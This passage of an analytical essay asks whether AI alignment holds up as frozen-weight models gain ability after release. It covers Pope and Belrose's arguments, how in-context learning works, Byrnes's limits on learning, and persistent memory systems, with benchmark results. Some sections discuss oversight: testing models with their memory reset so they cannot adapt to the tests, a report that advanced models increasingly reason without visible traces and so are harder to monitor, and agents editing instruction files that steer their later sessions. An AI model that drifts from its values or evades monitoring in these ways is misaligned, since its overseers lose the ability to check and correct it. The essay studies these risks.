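Pope also expects alignment to keep up for a separate reason: alignment methods seem to keep working when developers change how they build models. The essay lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways of dividing computation between model size and training data. Pope expects no catastrophic interference between any of the techniques and any of the advances, except for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, though a few pairs would need ordinary engineering work. This is a prediction about 88 pairs, and Pope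 calls for researchers to measure the interference. All the listed advances were also made by people. A new method for training models more cheaply has little to do with what they value, while a model's own discoveries might affect those values directly.

Pope does allow for rapid change by two other routes. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. Or they could seek out and refine their own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, a system might run a fast cycle of experiments and learn from the results. Pope considers the second route riskier, because models get their values much more from their data than from their design, and strange feedback loops could carry them away from human values. Pope also considers this route closer to human culture.

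Pope still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and because a system cannot get far in a new field without collecting new data there. But Pope concedes that the longer-term effects of training models on the output of earlier models are less predictable. This matters for the third step of the argument, because a system's disposition can drift even with an update at every step if its own activity increasingly determines what the updates are about.

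### After the last update

The critics' first premise, that gradient descent corrects a model at every step, applies only to training. Once a developer releases a frozen-weight model, it receives no gradient updates until someone resumes training. If a model trained in January picks up a bad habit from its notes in May, gradient descent does not correct the habit.

Belrose compares AI training to animals' innate reward systems, which directly update an animal's brain as it learns. Belrose credits these systems with the motives found in nearly all humans, such as empathy, parental instinct and the desire for revenge. An anthropologist 100,000 years ago might have predicted that such motives would last. For AI systems, Belrose writes, "we are the innate reward system." But a person's reward system keeps working throughout life, so hunger and affection still shape people at 60. In a frozen-weight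 model, the equivalent stops at release, although the model is still used in new situations.

Pope's account of human history has a similar consequence. Pope argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one, because each person's brain learns afresh from the rewards and surprises of its own time. If so, human evolution is unlike a frozen-weight model, which is a finished system that meets unfamiliar inputs. The objection weakens evolution as evidence about what will happen to released models, but for the same reason it provides no evidence that they will be fine.

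The critics can still say that freezing has an advantage, because a model that receives no updates cannot lose its good dispositions. *AI is easy to control* relies on a similar point when it says that developers can test a model in many simulated situations, resetting its memory each time so that it never adapts to the tests. Byrnes accepts that this works for current language models, but not that it would work for a system that learns by changing its weights. He argues that even reading the morning newspaper would change such a system, so the earlier test results might no longer apply. Belrose replied that developers could include the learning in the tests.

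A frozen-weight model with a memory falls between these two cases. Its weights are the ones the developer tested, but resetting its memory for a test removes what has changed since release. The critics' conclusion would apply to this model if the dispositions it acquired in training persisted regardless of what it later read, wrote down or worked out. That would require training to generalise well, and the frequency of past updates does not show that it does.

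In the discussion under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, one commenter explains why later situations are likely to vary widely. If employers could instantly clone any adult, the commenter predicts, there would be heavy demand for a capable generalist, because no catalogue of ready-made experts could include every combination of skills that a real job requires, such as rural Florida zoning law together with anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparation. The generalist would have to learn the missing skills on the job and would never finish. If AI systems are used in the same way, each copy will end up in a niche that its developer did not foresee. The commenter objects to plans that test an AI once in a standard way and then assume that it won't change much wherever it goes.

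## Learning within the context window

An employer who uses that generalist model for a building project in rural Florida will paste the county's zoning rules into the context and expect the model to apply them, rather than wait for the developer to train a new version on them. If the model applies the rules correctly, it has learned in context, with no change to its weights.

In-context learning is the fastest way for a released model to gain capability, because it can take effect within a single answer. The gains are lost when the session ends unless they are saved. How much in-context learning could add to a speed mismatch therefore depends on how much capability a model can gain within one context. Researchers disagree on this, partly because they disagree about what a model is doing when it learns from examples.

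### How attention uses earlier text

Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the newest token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score for how well they match. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, counting those with high scores more heavily, and passes the total on. The weights fix how the layer computes queries, keys and values, but the results also depend on the input, so the same weights can give different predictions after different examples.

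Suppose a report mentions an engineer named Marta Quillfeather, whose surname never appears in the training text. When "Marta" comes up again, the model can predict "Quillfeather". A circuit called an induction head can do this. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces one in a small transformer. One attention layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quillfeather" carries a record of "Marta". A later layer matches the new "Marta" to that record and raises the probability that "Quillfeather" comes next.

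### Networks that kept learning with fixed weights

Researchers built networks that learn from their input long before chatbots existed. In 2016, two groups did so by training recurrent networks with reinforcement learning. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one input to the next. Both groups trained theirs on a long series of related tasks instead of a single one. This method is called meta-reinforcement learning, in which one learning process produces another.

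A common test was the bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out and has a fixed number of pulls, so every pull on a new machine is one fewer for the best machine found so far. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave their network a new set of machines in every round and fed its last action and the payoff back to it as input. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the weights to raise the total payoff over a whole round.

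On new sets of five machines with ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average. Random choice won 5.0 times, and the Gittins index, a method designed by hand for this kind of problem, won 6.6 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times, compared with 250 for random choice and 464 for the Gittins index. The same kind of network did as well as the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the training.

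In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 rounds with two slot machines. They then fixed its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new rounds of 100 pulls each. The network did better than two standard methods, though not as well as the Gittins index. A network that received no information about payoffs performed at chance, so the improvement within a round depended on receiving that information as input.

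The procedure that such a network learns can differ from the one that trained it. Wang and colleagues point out that it can learn at a different rate and explore differently. This is a small laboratory version of an outer loop producing a faster inner loop, although, as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, both loops belong to a single network. Unlike people, the network could not build on earlier discoveries, because the experimenters reset its internal state before each new task. They also trained it to maximise the same payoffs that it pursued within a round, whereas people pursue things that selection never rewarded as such.

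OpenAI's GPT-3 made this kind of learning famous in 2020. Given a few English words with their French translations, a language model can often translate the next word, even though its developer trained it to predict ordinary text, not to learn from lists of examples. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, regard "in-context learning" as a new name for an idea that goes back to papers from 1990. GPT-3 was new in that the ability appeared without anyone training for it directly, which is also why it is hard to say how it works.

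### One attention layer as one gradient step

One proposal is that the model runs a small training process inside its forward pass. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can produce exactly the same prediction as one gradient update.

Take two example pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask what output goes with the input 3. A learner that assumes y = w × x has only one weight, the slope w. If w starts at 0, the learner predicts 0 for both examples and falls short by 2 and by 4. With half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, a gradient update multiplies each shortfall by its input, adds up the results and multiplies by the step size. For a step size of 0.2:

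new w = 0 + 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

The learner now predicts 2 × 3 = 6, which is right.

A linear attention layer gets the same answer without computing a slope. ("Linear" means that it leaves out the softmax, the operation that normally turns the scores into proportions.) Let the keys be the example inputs, 1 and 2, the values be their outputs, 2 and 4, and the query be the new input, 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. If the layer's weights include a factor of 0.2, its output is:

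0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6

The two calculations do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a slope and then applies it to the new input. Attention compares the new input with each example and then combines the results. In the attention layer, nothing has changed except the numbers passing through it. (The paper averages the loss over the examples, so its learning rate for this case would be 0.4.)

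The step size of 0.2 was convenient because it reaches the right slope in one step. With 0.1, the first step gives a slope of 1 and a prediction of 3, the second gives 1.5 and 4.5, and the third gives 1.75 and 5.25. Each further step takes another layer, so K layers can carry out about K steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that depth in a transformer corresponds to computation time.

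A construction by hand shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear attention layers on random problems of this type, typically with ten examples of ten inputs each, and never repeated a problem. Once corrected for scale, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, apparently because they had also learned to transform the inputs between steps.

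The paper calls these networks mesa-optimisers, meaning trained models that themselves carry out optimisation. Pope's requirements for repeating the human case included an inner optimiser, but the one in these experiments only reduces the error on a handful of number pairs, and it stops after as many steps as the network has layers. According to the paper, its findings probably explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

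### What language models do with examples

Transformers can run gradient descent, but this doesn't show that language models do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the supporting experiments trained transformers on the same kind of problem that they later had to learn in context, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The weights constructed to run gradient descent also differ from those of real models. In LLaMa-7B, an early language model from Meta, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the weights that produce queries and keys to be zero, but far fewer are.

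The gradient update is a sum over the examples, so swapping the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) leaves it unchanged. Language models, however, often change their answers when the examples are reordered. This does not rule out every kind of gradient descent. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), when each token can use information only from earlier ones, as in a language model, the construction becomes a version that learns from one example at a time. Such a version can depend on order, and it may never converge on the best answer. Shen and colleagues compared LLaMa-7B with two order-sensitive variants of gradient descent and found that the model's in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order.

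Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning directly by giving LLaMa-7B up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, either in its context or as fine-tuning data. The two methods raised the probabilities of different words, and in-context learning was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and on 512 examples it gave 69%. They suggest that examples in the context may help a model recognise a task it can already do. They could test only a few guesses about which part of the model might do the learning, so they leave open whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that no part of the model does anything like a gradient step.

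Newer comparisons also find differences between fine-tuning and in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 18 open models, which learned an artificial language with strict grammatical rules from the same example strings under both methods. A model passed if it gave correct strings higher probabilities than strings with small mistakes. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on different languages. Both methods produced similar probabilities while the models had only partly learned the language, but the probabilities diverged as the models improved. In-context learning also depended much more on model size and on which tokens stood for the language's symbols. If the two methods were the same procedure, the choice of tokens should not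 matter so much more for one than for the other.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that even on simple regression, trained transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Such a method also takes account of how the slope of the loss changes, so it needs fewer steps. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) adds that it is unclear whether results from simplified networks carry over to standard ones at all.

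*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads in real language models. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate, such as "give the opposite". According to the summary of these findings in *When Context Sticks* (2026), larger models rely mainly on function-vector heads when they learn from a few examples, and induction heads may be precursors to them during training.

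The gradient account also has some support. People sometimes show a model its earlier attempts, with a score for each, and ask for a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that attention can combine such attempts in much the same way as the reinforcement-learning update that gives more weight to high-scoring attempts. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

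The comparison with evolution depends more on whether the model learns something new or retrieves something it already had than on whether the mechanism is gradient descent. Gibson and colleagues found both learning and retrieval in a small transformer. They trained it on sequences in which each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol, and each sequence followed one of K sets of probabilities. When K was small, the network memorised all the sets and used the context to identify the right one, so it failed on sequences that followed a new set. When K was large enough, it worked out the probabilities from the context and could handle sets that were not in its training data. At intermediate values of K, it first learned to generalise and then, with more training, switched to memorising.

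A model that recognises a familiar task is using an ability it already had when its developer tested it, even if the tests didn't reveal it, whereas a model that works out something new has gained an ability since the tests. Large language models train on extremely varied text, which by analogy should favour working out new things, but also gives them a huge number of tasks to recognise. On real tasks, researchers often can't tell from the answers alone which of the two a model has done.

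### Byrnes's limit on learning in context

In 2026, Byrnes argued that in-context learning cannot replace changes to the weights, however long the context. His standard for real continual learning is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that became an expert by playing against itself, or a person after 20 years in a new career. Both acquire new ways of thinking about their subject, and each new idea makes others possible. He thinks longer contexts and better notes only help a model keep track of information.

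He illustrates the claim with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose a developer trains a language model on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. A user then fills the model's context with linear algebra textbooks and asks difficult questions whose answers are not in them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, for reasons that come from the structure of a transformer:

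- The ideas depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) before understanding what it means to multiply by a matrix.
- Understanding them therefore takes many steps in sequence. A forward pass allows only as many as its layers can perform.
- The next forward pass uses the same weights, so it has to make sense of the textbooks again from the beginning.
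- Notes that the model writes along the way are simply more text to make sense of. If the textbooks were unintelligible, the notes will be too.

A human student differs at the third step. After a few weeks of study, her brain has changed, and she can easily read a sentence that meant nothing to her before. Sending her notes back to herself at the start of the course would help little, because her earlier self would still have to do the learning. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks the private notes of the mathematicians who invented the matrix would not help the model.

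The argument is right that depth is a limit. Even if every layer of Llama 3.1 405B performed one gradient step and did nothing else, a single forward pass could perform only 126 steps. Byrnes has in mind learning that runs for millions of steps. Citing von Oswald and colleagues, he accepts that a model might reproduce what people learn in about a minute, but not what a community of researchers would learn in a century.

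Byrnes's supporting evidence is less direct. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that some people at the frontier of their fields find that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models have more trouble with unusual private software than with common tasks. These observations fit his account, but they would also fit a weaker one in which models can learn in context, though slowly or unreliably. Byrnes also expects that somebody will eventually build a system that learns continually by changing its weights, so he does not offer his argument as reassurance about AI in general.

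Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, but a related test appeared in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on text written before 1931. The training text came to 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and similar material, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). The researchers tested models of this kind on programming in Python, a language from the 1990s, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. The models had up to 100 chances at each problem.

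In one problem, a model trained on the old text was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. The model solved it by repeating the encoding formula with a minus sign in place of the plus. Its training text contained no computer code, so it had learned something from its context. But the idea of reversing a cipher is old enough that it could have appeared in the pre-1931 training text, and the model only had to make a small change to the formula it was given. The result shows that a model can use an unfamiliar notation to express a familiar idea, which is much less than Byrnes's experiment would require.

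Models can pick up new structure too if their training has prepared them for it. Bau Lab's *In-Context Algebra* trained small transformers on sequences of facts about groups, which are sets with a rule for combining their elements, like adding hours on a clock. Each sequence assigned symbols to elements at random, so the model had to infer from context what each symbol stood for. The transformers became nearly perfect on new sequences about the types of group in their training and could also handle groups absent from their training. This counts against the claim that new symbols must remain meaningless to a model with fixed weights. However, the transformers were trained only on such puzzles, each far shallower than a course in linear algebra.

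### Writing things down and cached activations

Most people who replied to Byrnes accept the limit on a single forward pass but deny that it applies to many passes in a row. When a model writes a token, the output of its last layer affects the text that its first layer reads next. A model that reasons in writing can therefore carry out a calculation with far more sequential steps than it has layers. One participant suggested that a model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and use it in later passes without repeating the work.

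Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain such explanations already. He accepts that a model with a long enough scratchpad could in principle imitate any computer, but says it might do so without understanding the program it was running. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

The same participant also appealed to cached activations. While a model reads, the software stores the keys and values that each attention layer computes, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. These stored numbers work rather like updated weights for the next token, because they are fixed quantities that shape how the model handles what it reads. In the small worked example, the stored pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) did the same job as a slope of 2. If a model wrote a good explanation of matrices, the stored numbers for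 its last few tokens might contain a usable version of the concept.

How well they substitute depends on which layers can read them. A layer can use only what the same layer computed for earlier tokens, and that draws only on the layers below it. Something that layer 7 computes at one token can reach layer 4 at a later token only through the text. Each written token also carries little information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it can carry at most 17 bits, while the layer that produced it was working with thousands of numbers. The participant agreed that these limits exist but thought that models might manage anyway by spreading an explanation over many tokens.

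Reinforcement learning could improve their chances by teaching a model to write explanations that its early layers can use, to produce several versions of each one, and to notice when an explanation has not worked and look for another. The way information is written affects how well a model can use it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed only how they described a network of connected points to a model. Accuracy varied by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that learned to choose good descriptions could therefore perform much better, though the result also suggests that the tested model had a weak grasp of the underlying structure.

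Byrnes doubts that training, whether by imitation or reinforcement learning, can produce the kind of learner he has in mind. He especially criticizes experiments in which a transformer is trained to imitate another program that is learning a game, and then seems to learn in the same way. In the cases he examined, he saw no sign that the transformer had found a better strategy than any it had been shown, so it might have learned how to play the game rather than how to learn. This objection does not apply to the 2016 bandit experiments, which trained networks on rewards rather than on a teacher's behavior. But a bandit player only has to estimate a few probabilities, and Duan and colleagues found that their training method became less effective as the number of pulls grew.

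In a long context, a model can also lose what it learned earlier. Irie and colleagues showed networks examples of one image-sorting task and then another, and found that learning the second task in context could wipe out the first. They largely fixed this by training the networks to do well on both tasks at the end of the sequence. The resulting learners beat hand-designed methods on a standard test with handwritten digits, but on harder tests they still had limitations compared with methods that start from a pretrained model. Networks with fixed weights can therefore largely avoid this forgetting, but these networks had to be trained specifically to do so.

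One author replied that, whoever is right about linear algebra, AI systems could automate much of AI research without inventing concepts that deep, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed ideas, which training has put into the weights. A model would then need only modest additions from its context. A speed mismatch does not require deep new concepts either, since a few pages of instructions for a tool can greatly change what an agent can do. The context can also change what a model tends to do, sometimes for the worse.

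### AI mathematics and hidden reasoning in late 2026

AI results from later in 2026 make part of Byrnes's evidence look out of date. He had said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models were not producing useful new conceptual frameworks. In *The Mathocalypse*, from October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI had released that month. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some notoriously difficult problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

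A new construction makes it hard to argue that AI systems only rearrange their training text in obvious ways. Byrnes could still keep his main claim, because a new construction is not necessarily a new field of concepts like linear algebra.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. More of the work must therefore be happening within forward passes, where the depth limit applies. Models are evidently doing more with the available depth, but this could be because training has put more ready-made knowledge and methods into their weights. If so, this would fit Byrnes's view that understanding has to be in the weights before a model can use it.

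Neither report shows whether the new ideas were learned in context. The model behind the proof might have combined methods already in its weights. It might have developed the construction over a long stretch of written reasoning, with later steps relying on concepts it had introduced earlier, which is the kind of learning Byrnes doubts. Or further training between attempts might have changed its weights. The finished proof would read the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need the full record of the work and a test of whether the same model can use the new construction without its earlier reasoning in the context.

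## Memory that lasts from one session to the next

Persistent memory carries some of what a model learns in one session into later ones. Notes like the coding assistant's can build up over months, so memory could give a frozen-weight model much more ability than one conversation can.

### The write and retrieve cycle

Most memory systems for agents repeat the same steps:

1. The agent attempts a task.
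2. It receives an outcome, such as a failed test, a complaint or the right answer.
3. The model reads the record of its attempt together with the outcome and writes a lesson, often a single sentence.
4. The software stores the lesson outside the model.
5. When a new task arrives, the agent or the software searches the store for relevant lessons.
6. The software adds the best matches to the context, and the model works on the task with those lessons in view.

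In terms of f(w, c), the cycle improves c and leaves w alone.

Many systems search by meaning. A separate network converts each stored lesson into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software converts the new task in the same way and returns the lessons whose lists are closest to the task's. A search for "parcel never arrived" can find a lesson about lost deliveries, although the two share no words.

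The stored text may be a fact, such as the address of a test server, or a procedure (often called a skill), such as the steps for publishing a new version of a website. It may also be a standing instruction, such as "run the tests before saving any change". Claude Code stores these separately, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which loads in full at the start of every session. The model writes its own notes in other files, and skills load only when a task needs them.

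The separation is not strict, because a user can ask Claude to add something to CLAUDE.md. Claude then edits instructions that its later sessions will read, which could change what it tends to do as well as what it can do. Claude Code passes both kinds of file to the model as ordinary text, which the model usually follows but can ignore, so a company that wants to rule out an action has to block it in the software's settings.

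### One lesson in a simulated bank

Tablan and colleagues, who work for The Memory Company, measured what this cycle adds to an agent that can already look things up. They tested the company's own memory system, Spark, on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, where a second language model played the customer. The agents had to search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules. An attempt succeeded if it left the bank's database in exactly the right state.

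Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, trying every task once before trying any a second time. The baseline agent could search all the documents but kept nothing between trials. The other agents had the same documents and a memory that started empty.

In an invented example that follows the study's rules, a customer who travels often wants the card with the highest cash back and refuses to pay an annual fee. The agent searches the documents, applies for the wrong card and fails the task. After the conversation, it receives the correct sequence of actions and a list of how its own actions differed. It then writes a rule to apply for the correct card, identified by name, when a frequent traveller wants the most cash back and refuses any annual fee. It stores the rule with a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation. If the rule leaves out a decisive detail, such as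 the card's name, the software rejects it and lists what is missing.

In the next trial, the simulated customer words the request differently. The agent searches its memory, finds the rule, checks that it fits this customer and applies for the right card. Afterwards it rates the rule as helpful, so the rule ranks higher in later searches.

Another group of agents found out only whether each attempt had succeeded. After a failure, they could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. A note such as "Do not apply for this card" helps much less when the bank offers many cards, because it rules out only one of them.

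| Model | What the agent had | Success per trial | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Documents only | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Documents, memory, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Documents, memory, verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Documents only | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Documents, memory, verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

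With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often per trial as the baseline, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline failed in all four trials. The second figure overstates the benefit a little, because the baseline would probably have solved a few of those 84 tasks in a second run. The agent with memory also passed three of the 22 on the first trial, before it had any lesson from those tasks, and it passed 13 of the 22 only once in four trials.

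The change over time is stronger evidence. Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 tasks on the first trial, close to the baseline's 6. On the fourth trial it solved 23, while the baseline did not improve. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48, so memory helped both the strong model and the weak one.

However, the lessons seem to have been narrow. When an agent reached the later tasks on its first pass, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet its first-trial success was about the same as the baseline's. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. The agents learned how to handle particular situations when they came up again, but there is little sign that they became better at banking in general.

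### Gains on new tasks and unfamiliar games

Lessons carried over better in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), where agents worked through a stream of different tasks without being told whether they had succeeded. A separate call to a language model judged each attempt, and the agent drew lessons from both successes and failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shops, forums and other websites, memory raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, Pro improved from 54.0% to 57.4%.

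The judge was right only 72.7% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues checked it on the shopping tasks. They then simulated judges of different accuracy and found similar success rates from 70% to 90% accuracy. Agents can evidently learn from unreliable feedback, at least when most of it is right.

In these tests, a lesson might only remind a model of something it already knew. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this less likely because it uses 20 invented text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times with fixed weights. Between its early and late rounds, Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points when it kept nothing from earlier rounds and by 16.9 points when it kept complete records of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could keep files and run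 calculations, improved by 23.8 and 23.0 points.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best student in each game improved by 21.6 points on average and reached a higher peak than any agent, but Opus 5.5 had a higher average score over all rounds. The students varied their strategies more, while agents often stuck with one that partly worked. These results count against the view that models can only retrieve what training put into their weights. But the hidden rules were simple, and learning them is much easier than learning linear algebra from scratch, which Byrnes thinks a frozen-weight model could not do.

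An agent can also improve through luck if it makes enough attempts. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 long tasks in areas such as science and software. The agent either worked continuously for 12 hours, keeping its files and feedback, or made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best one counted. It scored 43.0 when working continuously and 36.1 with separate attempts, so experience helped, but repeated attempts alone achieved most of the score.

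### Memory in commercial products

Memory is now a standard feature of the main assistants. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, at first as a list made up mostly of things users had asked it to remember. Since 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also compiled memories from past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version it began to release in June 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% in a year, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

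OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also turn past sessions into memory files, but the feature was off by default at launch. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in a separate instruction file or in the project's documentation.

Anthropic announced a similar process for business agents, called "dreaming", in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The process searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and successful methods, and the customer can choose to review its changes before they take effect. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that it can read up to 100 sessions at a time and builds a new, tidier memory while leaving the old one intact.

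Some customers report large gains. The legal AI company Harvey saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its tests of dreaming, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says memory cut first-pass errors by 97% at the retailer Rakuten. Neither announcement describes the tasks or the comparison in enough detail to judge how far the gains would extend to other work, so the controlled experiments are a better guide.

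### How text memory fails

A stored lesson is useless if the agent does not find it. *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, gives the example of someone preparing for a cable technician's visit who remembers that the last technician had trouble parking, and so arranges to leave a space free. Nobody would have thought to search for "parking", and a search for "technician" might return the last technician's name instead. The essay argues that this kind of recall requires a memory built into the network itself.

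Some of the essay's complaints are out of date, since agents can now edit, merge and delete their notes, but the parking problem remains. In the banking experiment, an agent saw a lesson only if it chose to search and used a suitable query. Loading all the notes every time would avoid this, but Anthropic warns that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules.

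Agents also write down false lessons. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single failed combination, one system added a rule against trying many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Complete records avoid this because the model can go back to the evidence. Kimi K3 improved more with them than with any method that condensed experience into lessons, although for Claude Opus 5 the records and the better condensing methods were about equal. But complete records fill the context much faster.

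Other lessons are true but too specific. When the characters and layouts changed from round to round while the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points per round to 2.2. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which position on a menu had worked and chose it again after the menu changed. Claude Opus 5's rate fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5, and in one run it applied a rule learned from earlier characters to new ones.

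Lessons can also become outdated. A user who once asked ChatGPT where to eat in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. OpenAI designed its new system to revise such memories as time passes, and ChatGPT's score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin.

### Training models to write better notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that these faults come mostly from a lack of skill. To write a good note, a model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy of itself would lack, and predict how that copy will respond to the note. Models have had little practice at this. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5, for example, tends to bring up a note at the start of its context even when the note is irrelevant.

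The essay proposes to train the skill directly by reinforcement learning. After a task, the model would write short memories, which later copies always see, and longer documentation, which they can open when needed. New copies would then attempt further tasks with this material. The reward for the whole sequence might be:

reward = combined score on all the tasks − penalty × length of the memories

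The essay suggests, as a guess, that about 89% of the later tasks should resemble the original, 10% should be quite different and 1% identical. Similar tasks reward useful notes, and different ones teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The penalty keeps the notes short, but it might also make them dense and hard for people to read. The proposal is an untested sketch, though it needs no new kind of training.

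Even good notes take up space. The essay imagines a model with a context window of a million tokens that keeps half of it free for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts:

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens a day, it would last for 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could read its predecessor's notes and compress them. The essay accepts that notes supply information rather than intelligence, and that intelligence improves only when the weights change. This is close to Byrnes's position, but the essay, unlike Byrnes, concludes that information plus a new model every few months would be enough for most jobs.

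### How much ability accumulates between releases

In some tests, adding memory improves scores as much as using a better model does. On WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory outscored the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without it. In the invented games, Claude Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points between its early and late rounds, about three times the 7.2-point gap between its average score and that of its successor, Opus 5.5. The games favour learning because their designers made prior knowledge nearly useless. Gains are smaller on familiar work, and memory added only 3.4 percentage points in the software-repair test.

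The gains also slow down. In *EdgeBench*, the average score over 134 tasks closely followed a curve with a ceiling:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent working, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β controls how steeply the score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, gaining only 0.4 points in the last two hours. These were single long runs, so they do not show whether the gains from months of notes on varied work would level off the same way.

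New weights appear to raise the rate of learning as well as the starting point. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, an OpenAI model from April 2026 improved about eight times as much within two hours as one from September 2025. Across the leading models, the two-hour improvement doubled roughly every three months. Some of this may be general ability that doesn't show in a first attempt, but either way each new frozen-weight model gains more in its first hours of work than the one before it. A model can therefore become considerably better at a particular job between weight changes, sometimes within a day, but the evidence for broad gains across unrelated jobs is much weaker.

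## Whether learning after release changes dispositions

A coding assistant that becomes much more capable between weight changes is a problem only if its disposition is wrong for what it can now do, which can happen in three ways.

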